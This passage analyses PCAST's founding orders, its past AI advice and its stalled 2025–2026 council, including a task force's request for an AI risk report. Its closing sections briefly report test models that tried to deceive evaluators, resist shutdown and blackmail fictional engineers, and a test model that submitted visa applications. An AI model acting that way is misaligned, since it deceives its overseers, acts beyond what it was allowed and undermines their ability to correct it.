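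Compared with Biden's list, the 2025 one looks like a retreat from climate and health. Trump removed energy, the environment and public health, and this comparison gives some textual support to Harvey's report that climate would "take a back seat", which the order alone does not. The support is modest because he had already removed the same three subjects in 2019, when he replaced Obama's order, so in 2025 he was returning to his earlier position. Racial equity is the only subject on Biden's list that Trump had not dealt with before, and the complaint about "group identity" in the 2025 purpose clause makes an oversight unlikely.

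The omissions also don't limit what the council can work on. Trump left public health out of his October 2019 order, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, but nothing in the text would have prevented his advisers from working on the virus. Energy is a better example, because the 2025 order doesn't name it, yet Trump gave seats to two nuclear executives. The list of subjects shows what a president wanted to be seen to care about when he signed, but it has been a poor guide to whom he then appointed.

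### Opening arguments about science

The executive orders of Clinton, the younger Bush and Obama cited the president's legal authority and established the council without first arguing for it. The elder Bush gave his reasons in an announcement, the White House's *Appointment of Members of the President's Council of Advisors* (1990). It praised American scientists for leading the world in "creating new knowledge" and connected science with economic competitiveness, a connection that dates back to PCAST's beginnings.

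Of the presidents since Clinton, Trump was the first to make a case in the order itself. The three opening paragraphs of his 2019 order were mostly cheerful. He said that Americans had built a system of innovation that was "the envy of the world", that foreign competition was fierce, and that closer ties among government, industry and universities would produce the next discoveries. He did not criticize how scientists did their work.

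Biden replaced this with two sentences. The first committed his administration to "evidence-based decisions guided by the best available science and data" and referred to a memorandum on scientific integrity that he issued the same day. The second instructed officials across the government to seek the best scientific advice available. These sentences can be read as a rebuke to the previous administration, though Biden did not accuse anyone. The purpose clause of the 2025 order contains no equivalent to them.

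Biden had been concerned with how officials used science. In 2025 Trump instead criticized the people who produce it, or at least "agendas" that had "distorted truth" and "undermined the integrity of research". No earlier president since Clinton had used a PCAST order to argue that American science had gone wrong. The criticism also fits awkwardly with Trump's own 2019 order, in which he described research institutions as part of an enviable system. In 2025 he said they needed "reinvigorating", but gave no evidence of what had happened to them in between.

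A scientist whom Trump invited to join the council might reasonably have wondered whether Trump wanted advice about research or agreement that much of it was corrupt. If that doubt put people off joining, it did real harm, but the harm is difficult to measure because nobody outside the White House knows who declined.

### Whether the changes alter what the council is for

Trump's order reads most plainly as a standard PCAST order with a new preamble and a new chair. Its duties are those of the 2019 order, its procedures are mostly Biden's, and the laws that give the council its computing and nanotechnology roles are the same. Early trade press coverage also treated the order as standard. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO to Establish Science & Tech Advisory Council* presented it as an order for a general science and technology council and described its purpose with the White House's phrases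 about innovation and competitiveness.

The alternative reading is that the preamble and the chair turned a general science council into a means of winning a technological race. Supporters of this reading can cite the membership, which Taylor called "a striking departure" from earlier councils. The order refers to dominance and entrepreneurs, and it seems to have produced a council of technology executives.

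The earlier orders make that inference doubtful. Trump's 2019 preamble also mentioned AI, dominance, entrepreneurs and private-sector innovation, yet more than half of the people who served on that council were university scientists. The rule on who may be an outside member doesn't support the inference either. Trump's 2025 order reused Biden's sentence about "distinguished individuals and representatives" and his call for "diverse perspectives and expertise", adding only education to the fields. The difference in membership came from the presidents' own choices. Under nearly identical wording that left them almost entirely free, Biden chose mostly university scientists and Trump chose mostly technology executives.

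The change in who chairs the council probably matters more. A council that works largely on request will tend to study what the people entitled to make requests care about, and in 2025 those people included an official responsible for AI for the first time. His influence was limited because the order gave these powers to the co-chairs together, and Kratsios was the other co-chair. Even so, an AI adviser who wanted a report on chips or data centres no longer had to persuade the science adviser to request it as a favour, because he now helped run the council.

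It is unclear how much this mattered in practice, because the council had outside experts under a sitting AI adviser, as the order describes, for only about a day. Sacks announced the end of his White House job the day after Trump named the first outside members. After that, his influence depended on Trump's wish to keep him and on his standing with the members, an arrangement that any of the earlier orders would also have allowed.

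The preamble changed very little about the council's purpose, and the 2025 order left its legal duties as they were in 2019. The order's provision for the chair differs from every earlier order in who can direct the council's attention, but only while someone holds the office. A later president who wanted a general science council again could keep sections 3 to 5 almost unchanged and replace a few words in section 2.

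## What earlier councils advised on AI

Before 2025, Trump's 2019 order was the only founding order to mention AI, but the councils of Obama, Trump and Biden all gave advice relevant to it. This was partly because Congress requires regular reviews of federal computing research, regardless of what a president's order says.

### The Obama council's computing reviews

Obama's council reviewed the federal computing research programme in 2010 and 2015. In between, it issued a "progress report" on the first review, which Lynch (2013) announced to librarians and researchers in *New PCAST report on Networking & Information Tech R&D*. The 2015 review's subjects included cybersecurity, health, big data, privacy and high-end computing. It came close to AI when it called for more research on how people interact with computers and robots.

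The council's most lasting advice on computing was to update the shared budget categories under which agencies report their computing research. It recommended this in 2013 and 2015, when the categories had not changed since the 1990s. A temporary committee updated them in 2016, defining three new categories, keeping four and revising the rest. Robotics got its own category in fiscal year 2017 and AI in fiscal year 2020, according to PCAST's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program Review* (2021).

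The clearest link between PCAST's advice and a budget line for AI is indirect. The council asked for modern budget categories in general, and officials added the AI category about four years later, under a different president. The category also makes AI funding appear to have grown faster than it did, because officials moved some existing programmes into it from a category for large-scale data.

### The first Trump council and the "industries of the future"

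According to Schwarber's *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur ‘Industries of the Future’* (2020), Kelvin Droegemeier, OSTP director and chair of Trump's first council, used the council's first meeting in late 2019 to ask for a report on "industries of the future", the White House's name for AI, quantum information science, advanced manufacturing, advanced communications and biotechnology. Officials had therefore chosen the subject before the members met. Minutes from PCAST (2020) describe it as a key priority of the administration.

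Three subcommittees did the work. University scientists were in the majority on the council, but company executives chaired all three groups: Cathy Bessant of Bank of America, A. N. Sreeram of Dow and Darío Gil of IBM Research. Members also visited the Joint Genome Institute, a federal research centre, in January 2020. The council approved the recommendations on 30 June, about seven months after it first met. They included:

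- at least one AI institute in every state, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) would set up at an estimated cost of $1 billion over five years
- $500 million over five years for national quantum computing facilities
- 50 grants of up to $1 million each for local boards that would help people retrain for technical jobs
- two large research institutes, one applying AI to manufacturing and the other to biotechnology

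The council wanted the AI money to support work on trustworthy AI, security, privacy and systems that can learn from less data. Its retraining plan was less convincing. Members hoped the boards would bring "millions of Americans" into technical jobs by 2025, but the grants, at most $50 million in total, would only have paid to set up the boards, and most of the training would have needed other funding.

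Droegemeier promised that the report would not "sit on a shelf", and Congress acted on some of the same subjects. In December 2020, Kratsios, then the US Chief Technology Officer, told the council he hoped two bills would pass as part of the annual defence act. According to the minutes from PCAST (2020), he said one included a plan to raise yearly federal research spending on the five industries to $10 billion by 2025, and to double spending on AI and quantum research by 2022. The other would create a National AI Initiative and include NSF's AI institutes.

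Both became law, but the first called for a spending plan and did not appropriate money. *CIV: Industries of the Future Act of 2020*, a short summary of that measure, describes a report to Congress on federal investments and a new council to coordinate the work. The second gave the AI institutes firmer support, though NSF was already planning the first six when PCAST reported. PCAST's own contribution was the target of one institute per state. It had mostly endorsed and enlarged a programme that the White House was already pursuing, which may be why officials received the report so warmly.

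### The January 2021 computing review

Trump's first council also reviewed the federal computing programme, as the law required. More than five years had passed since the last review, partly because there was no PCAST for almost three of them. Shane Wall of the computer company HP led the review and presented *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program Review* to the council in December 2020 (Wall, 2020). The reviewers relied on agencies' budget reports, their strategic plans and information from the programme's director. A federally funded policy institute supplied research staff.

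The council called the programme's work on AI "an exemplar for coordination". More than 30 agencies had been coordinating their AI research through a working group since 2018. The council recommended that the coordination continue, and advised against "wholesale reorganizations" of the programme. It also wanted officials to show which AI spending was new and which they had moved from older categories.

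Members were more critical of the programme's coverage of computer chips. It coordinated research on software and the design of computer systems, but not on electronic components, so they recommended adding microelectronics. By fiscal year 2025, the programme had added a budget category for electronics that was not on the 2021 list. Biden's council later wrote that the 2021 recommendations had led to "some changes" in the categories, but did not name them. The electronics category was probably one, although officials had other reasons to pay attention to chips by then.

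The council also recommended stronger efforts to attract and keep foreign students and scientists in computing. Schwarber had noted that the council's 2020 report called this critically important without proposing any specific action. The review proposed one, but the council delivered the review in Trump's last month in office, leaving him almost no time to respond.

### The Biden council's AI sessions in 2023

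Biden's council held two public sessions on AI in San Diego on 19 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. PCAST's minutes summarise talks by six outside speakers. The first session covered AI in science. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, described a weather model that ran about 45,000 times faster than conventional ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained how AlphaFold had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, each of which could take years to work out in a laboratory. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was also enthusiastic but worried that industry was increasingly dominating AI research and hiring away its talent.

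The second session dealt with AI's effects on society, and its speakers were less optimistic:

- Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, said ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor. He called for better ways to tell when such systems succeed or fail.
- Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, feared that AI would worsen inequality as earlier office and factory automation had, by replacing workers' tasks without creating new ones. He thought a better outcome was possible, but only after "a significant regulatory shock".
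- Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, had sent AI-written letters to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators as an experiment. She warned that fake letters could make a policy seem more popular than it was.

The council heard evidence on jobs and democracy as well as on science. McKenzie (2024) reported in *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* that members briefed Biden on AI in September.

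### The April 2024 report on AI in research

Biden's October 2023 request for a report on AI in research was narrower than those sessions, because he assigned questions about national security, labour markets, education and criminal justice to other bodies. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) kept to this division, so it did not cover Acemoglu's and Kreps's main concerns. It did discuss the risks that AI poses to science itself, such as biased data, false results and heavy energy use.

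Tao and Greene's working group had ten members, five from universities and five from companies (Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Google Cloud and 3M). University members made up a smaller share of the group than of the full council. The group also consulted outsiders, and PCAST's slides list officials from OSTP and the National Security Council and three people from the National AI Advisory Committee.

The group made five recommendations:

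- expand the sharing of AI models, data and computing power, above all by fully funding the National AI Research Resource
- give approved researchers secure access to more federal data
- support AI research that joins universities, companies and government laboratories
- consider requiring scientists who receive federal grants to plan for responsible use of AI
- encourage new ways of working with AI assistants, without trying to automate as much as possible

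Members disagreed about some of what AI had achieved. Tao told the council that materials scientists had used AI to predict millions of new, stable materials. Greene later said that nobody in her field, which studies materials such as superconductors, believed DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new ones. Tao replied that laboratory experiments were the final test. Greene's questioning of a celebrated result from a large company is a good example of what independent specialists can add to a council.

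### What happened to the National AI Research Resource

The council's main request was the National AI Research Resource, a proposed shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. Congress had created a task force to plan the resource, through the same defence act that set up the National AI Initiative. By April 2024 it existed only as a small pilot running on donated resources, according to Tao in PCAST's minutes. Dally, of Nvidia, told the council that it was critical to authorise and fund the full version immediately. He said the United States risked losing its lead in AI through underinvestment, and noted that India had just announced $1.2 billion for a national AI infrastructure.

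Nvidia sells the chips such a resource would need, so an earlier council had the same kind of conflict of interest as the present one. The professors also had an interest, since academic researchers would receive the computing power. But the members' interests differed. Greene hoped that shared models would free scientists from depending on a few technology companies, which those companies may not want.

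The White House planned to celebrate the report on 6 May 2024, together with the pilot's first release of computing power to researchers, according to WKNO's *NAIRR PCAST opportunities at the AI research frontier* (2024). Biden had commissioned the report, but its main recommendation needed money from Congress, and full funding did not follow while he was in office. In December 2024 the resource was still a pilot, and the bill to establish it permanently had not passed.

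### The December 2024 computing review

Biden's council released one more piece of work on AI on 5 December 2024, the next review of federal computing research, with seven recommendations (White House, *PCAST Releases Report Reviewing the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development*, 2024). Saul Perlmutter and William Press, both university scientists, led a group that included Dally and three professors from outside the council. The group consulted officials from the White House, NSF, the Department of Energy and other agencies.

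PCAST's *Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2024) again called the programme useful and cost-effective, but its verdict on AI was very different from that of Trump's council four years earlier. It found that the programme did not yet appear ready for the "special moment of AI". The council counted 21 mentions of OSTP and 15 of NSF in Biden's 20,000-word AI order but none of the programme, which it called an oversight. It wanted the programme to contribute to the government's new AI projects and to lead some of them.

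The council also thought the budget categories resembled the computing of a decade earlier, even though one of them was now AI. Trump's council had advised small adjustments, but Biden's recommended redesigning the categories from scratch. It wanted agencies to separate research that improves a technology from research that only uses it. The National Institutes of Health, for example, reported more computing research than any other agency, largely because so much medical research uses big data and powerful computers. The programme's budget request for fiscal year 2024 was $10.9 billion, and it was hard to tell how much of the AI share would fund research to improve AI.

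These recommendations came too late for Biden to do much about them. Trump revoked the AI order less than two months later, so the computing officials no longer had a programme of work under it to join. Trump's officials could still use the advice on budget categories, which did not depend on the order. If the three-year limit is counted in fiscal years from this review, the next review is due by September 2028, a year after the present council's term ends.

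### Whether an order's wording predicts work on AI

What a president wrote about AI has some connection to how much his council worked on it. The DOE Office of Science lists three reports by Trump's first council: the 2020 recommendations, a further report on its proposed research institutes and the computing review. The plans behind all three included AI. Biden did not mention AI in his founding order, and PCAST listed it in a letter to him as one of several themes, alongside climate change, health, industrial innovation and national security.

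But Biden's council produced the most thorough report on AI, because he asked for one. Trump's council wrote about AI because Droegemeier asked for a report on five favoured industries. Droegemeier's request and the wording of the 2019 preamble probably both came about because the administration already cared about AI. Biden's request was enough to produce a report without similar wording.

The state of the technology mattered at least as much. Obama's council said little about AI when it reviewed federal computing in 2015, but by 2024 Biden's council thought AI might prove as important as the internet. A council appointed in 2026 would have found AI hard to avoid under any of the earlier orders.

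## What the council has been asked to do and has done since 2025

The present council does not seem to have met, so it has had little chance to work on AI or anything else. By early December 2026, more than 22 months after Trump signed the order, there appeared to be no public record of a meeting, a subcommittee or a report. The council had one known AI assignment, a report on the risks of AI that a White House task force had decided to commission in October.

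| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs the order |
| August 2025 | The council's executive director leaves |
| 29 September 2025 | Trump extends the council to 30 September 2027 |
| 19 February 2026 | House members ask for a report on the council's plans |
| 25 March 2026 | Trump names the first 13 outside members |
| 27 May 2026 | Trump adds Pam Bondi |
| 15 October 2026 | The Super Intelligence Force agrees to commission an AI risk report from the council |
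| 6 November 2026 | Officials cancel what would have been the council's first meeting |

### Fourteen months without outside members

Between January 2025 and March 2026, the council consisted of its two co-chairs and, for part of that time, an executive director, Lynne Parker, who left in August 2025. Officials had not announced a successor as of April 2026, according to *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), published by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

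Recent presidents' councils have been delayed at different stages. In his first term, Trump took 33 months to sign an order, but his council then met before the end of the year. Biden completed his council about eight months after his order, and the Department of Energy announced an open council meeting that same month. In his second term, Trump took 14 months to find members, and their first meeting was scheduled for seven months after that.

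The fairest way to compare the councils is by the time from inauguration to first meeting, which was about eight months under Biden and about 34 months in Trump's first term. By December 2026, more than 22 months into Trump's second term, his new council had not met, though it could still meet sooner than his first-term council did. The administration did not explain the delay.

### The House letter of February 2026

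On 19 February 2026, 25 members of the House wrote to Kratsios and Sacks to ask what the council was doing (Members of Congress, 2026). They complained that it had made no public effort to preserve American leadership in science and technology. As evidence, they cited the missing records of its progress and membership. They also noted that the newest PCAST material they could find on OSTP's website dated from 2021, and that OSTP's review of the administration's first year in science and technology did not mention PCAST.

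The OSTP review is stronger evidence than the website. OSTP published the review in January 2026 to advertise achievements, so it had every reason to include anything PCAST had done. The website is weaker evidence because it also lacks the reports that Biden's council published as late as December 2024. Their absence reflects how officials maintained the site rather than five years of inactivity.

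The signatories asked for "a formal report of PCAST's plans and updates" on advancing innovation. Most of their letter was about money. They objected that Trump's proposed fiscal year 2026 budget would have cut federal research and development by 22% and the National Institute of Standards and Technology by 43%, although Congress had since rejected the deepest cuts. On AI, they cited a 2021 recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that yearly federal research funding reach $32 billion by 2026. They calculated that the government had spent $3.3 billion over five years, "roughly one-tenth" of what the commission wanted. This compares a five-year total with a one-year target, so on their own figures the shortfall was larger than they said.

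PCAST could not have restored any of this funding, though it could have advised the president to ask for more, as earlier councils did.

Trump named the council's first members five weeks after the letter, and the appointments dealt with its complaint about membership. The announcement was much less than a formal report. As quoted in Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), its plan for the council was a single sentence about technology, the American workforce and "the Golden Age of Innovation". It is unclear whether Kratsios or Sacks ever replied to the letter.

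### The meeting that officials cancelled

The American Institute of Physics's science policy newsletter, *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026), listed "PCAST to hold first meeting" among its headlines. Its editors follow the council closely, so the word "first" is good evidence that the members had not met formally in the seven months since Trump appointed them.

The administration cancelled the council meeting due on Friday 6 November, according to an Energy Department spokesperson (Sunil, 2026, *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*). The department's website briefly gave 13 November as the new date, but the department withdrew that date by email.

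The White House did not respond when asked why the meeting was cancelled, according to 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters report. The account linked the cancellation to a sharp fall in technology shares the day before. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, instead linked it to the Democrats' sweeping victories in that week's midterm elections. Either explanation is possible, since a public meeting of technology billionaires would have been awkward after either event, but the only evidence for them is the timing. A new date appeared briefly, which suggests that somebody at the department expected the meeting to be postponed by a week.

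The members may have talked informally, and a working group could have started drafting without public notice. The plan to meet also suggests that officials had filed the council's FACA charter or expected to file it in time.

Some members had access to the White House outside council meetings. Huang, Zuckerberg and Su attended a lunch for technology leaders in the East Room on 29 September. An executive who can raise chip exports at such a lunch loses little when officials cancel a public meeting with minutes, but Martinis, the council's only university researcher, probably loses more.

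The elections may also change who asks about the council's progress. Representative Foushee, whose office released the February letter, is a Democrat, and Sunil reported that her party would take control of Congress in January 2027. Committee control would let Democrats compel testimony from industry leaders. One senior House Democrat had already called for AI executives to testify under oath, so some PCAST members might have to testify to Congress about AI before the council met to discuss the president's questions on the subject.

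### What the Super Intelligence Force is

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, described the Force as the government's attempt to put that accord into practice. He wrote that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of their most advanced AI.

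The Force consists of cabinet officials, other Trump appointees and White House staff. Jay Clayton chairs it, and Trump named Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor to lead it with him. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. PCAST has none either, but the Force's members can use the powers of their own offices, while PCAST's outside members have no such powers.

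The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on Thursday 15 October, which started a 120-day limit on its work (Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counting from that day, the Force has until 12 February 2027 to complete its task. On 3 December, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) described that task as assessing AI's risks and opportunities and recommending what the federal government's role should be.

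### How the PCAST report fits the Force's other work

At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report from PCAST that would evaluate AI risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can help people do harm as well as good, for example by designing either a drug or a pathogen
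- model control and accountability, which presumably means whether developers can keep an AI system within its limits and who answers for it when they can't

The Force kept the rest of its work inside the government. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the accord. Trump fired Cairncross in November after a wave of technology outages and chose Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, to replace him, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It is unclear whether Davies took over Cairncross's role in the working group.

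PCAST's part was to judge which risks are serious, while officials worked on what companies should report and whether they were keeping their promises. Ideally PCAST's work would come first, because a reporting system should be designed around the dangers that matter most, but the Force did not wait for it. Its leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so the warning came with no new legal duty.

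### By what route the request reaches the council

The word "commission" suggests more authority than the Force has. Under the 2025 order, published in the Federal Register, the council does not have to respond to a request from the Force unless the president, the co-chairs or the NSTC backs it. The simplest route is for Kratsios and Sacks to adopt the request as their own, though the members could also take up the subject without a request.

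No published document appears to show which route officials chose. The best clue is the original announcement of the November meeting, which said the council would advise the Force. The co-chairs had probably accepted the request by then, since the council is unlikely to have planned its first meeting around that subject against their wishes.

The council's main duty is to advise the president, so a report addressed only to Clayton's Force would be slightly irregular. Addressing it to Trump and copying it to the Force would solve the problem and make it harder for the Force to keep an unwelcome finding from him.

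### Whether the council can finish in time

Nobody has reported a separate deadline for PCAST's report, but the Force can use it only if it arrives before the Force writes its own recommendations. Biden's council, whose members had worked together for two years, took almost six months to produce its report on AI in research. Trump's first council took about seven months to produce its "industries of the future" report. The current council had less than four months from the Force's decision, and by 5 December, 51 of the 120 days had passed without a meeting.

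The full council would also have to meet to adopt the report. With the usual 15 days' notice, officials would need to announce the meeting by 28 January 2027, and a meeting announced that late would leave no time to make any changes members wanted. A small group and OSTP's staff could draft a short report in time, but a thorough assessment of three such different fields would be feasible only if the work started soon after 15 October.

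A late PCAST report on accountability could still be useful to the president, because in early 2027 it would come out during a dispute over AI rules. Democrats planned bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI and clarify when companies are liable for harm, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. The White House therefore has a reason to delay the report unless it expects the findings to support its position.

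### A risk report from a council founded on dominance

In the order's purpose clause, Trump treated AI mainly as something foreign competitors might exploit first, and did not mention accidents, misuse or loss of control. On 26 October 2026, eleven days after the Force's decision, the White House page on PCAST still described the council's purpose as "strengthening American leadership in science and technology".

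The two aims conflict less than they seem to in the first two areas. Protecting power grids from AI-assisted attacks and keeping terrorists from getting help with a pathogen are ordinary national security work, and a president who wants dominance has good reason to want both. Nguyen described the Force in similar terms, saying it should find new threats, "especially those posed by adversaries", while resisting overregulation.

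Model control is harder to reconcile with dominance, because the source of the danger may be a leading American AI company. Wasinger and Yang noted that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to deceive evaluators, resist shutdown and blackmail fictional engineers. If the council assessed this risk honestly, it might conclude that developers should test such systems for longer before releasing them. Longer testing could reduce the country's lead, or at least the companies would argue that it could. The order gives the council no guidance on how to weigh that loss. The council's duty to inform policymakers about security would cover the finding, but the order's purpose clause would give a reluctant co-chair reasons to soften it.

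The choice of areas also deserves some scepticism. Nguyen predicted that AI companies, if left to define safety themselves, would concentrate on three narrow measures: whether AI can develop itself, how much it can do in cyber, biological and chemical work, and how controllable it is. The Force's three areas overlap considerably with these. They leave out jobs, although the White House had made the workforce the council's focus in March, and some harms that Nguyen thought other groups would raise, such as leaks of personal information. They are still reasonable priorities, since a failure in any of them could do very great damage.

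### Whether the members have the expertise

The council is strongest on the first area. Several members run companies that operate or supply large computer networks and have to defend them against attack, and DeWitte and Mumgaard know how power plants work. None of the 14 outside members is a cybersecurity specialist by profession, but they employ many specialists they could ask for help.

The obvious gap in the council's expertise is biosecurity. FABBS counted four members with doctorates, all in physics and engineering. Friedberg's experience is in crops and farm data, which is of limited use in judging whether an AI model makes it easier to build a dangerous virus. Vaughan Cooper complained in March that the council had no biologist. That complaint was about competition with other countries, but it applies more strongly to this assignment.

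The council is well informed about model control but has little independence from the companies involved. Members such as Zuckerberg, Brin and Huang can find out how often advanced AI systems misbehave, which few outsiders can. But they would also help decide how strictly the government should hold their own companies or customers accountable. Bondi, a former attorney general, could advise on legal liability.

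Outside experts could fill much of this gap through a technical advisory group. Trump also had eight seats left, enough for a virologist, a security researcher and several people who study AI but don't sell it. The full council would still have to adopt whatever the group wrote, and could change the passages on accountability before the report reached the president.
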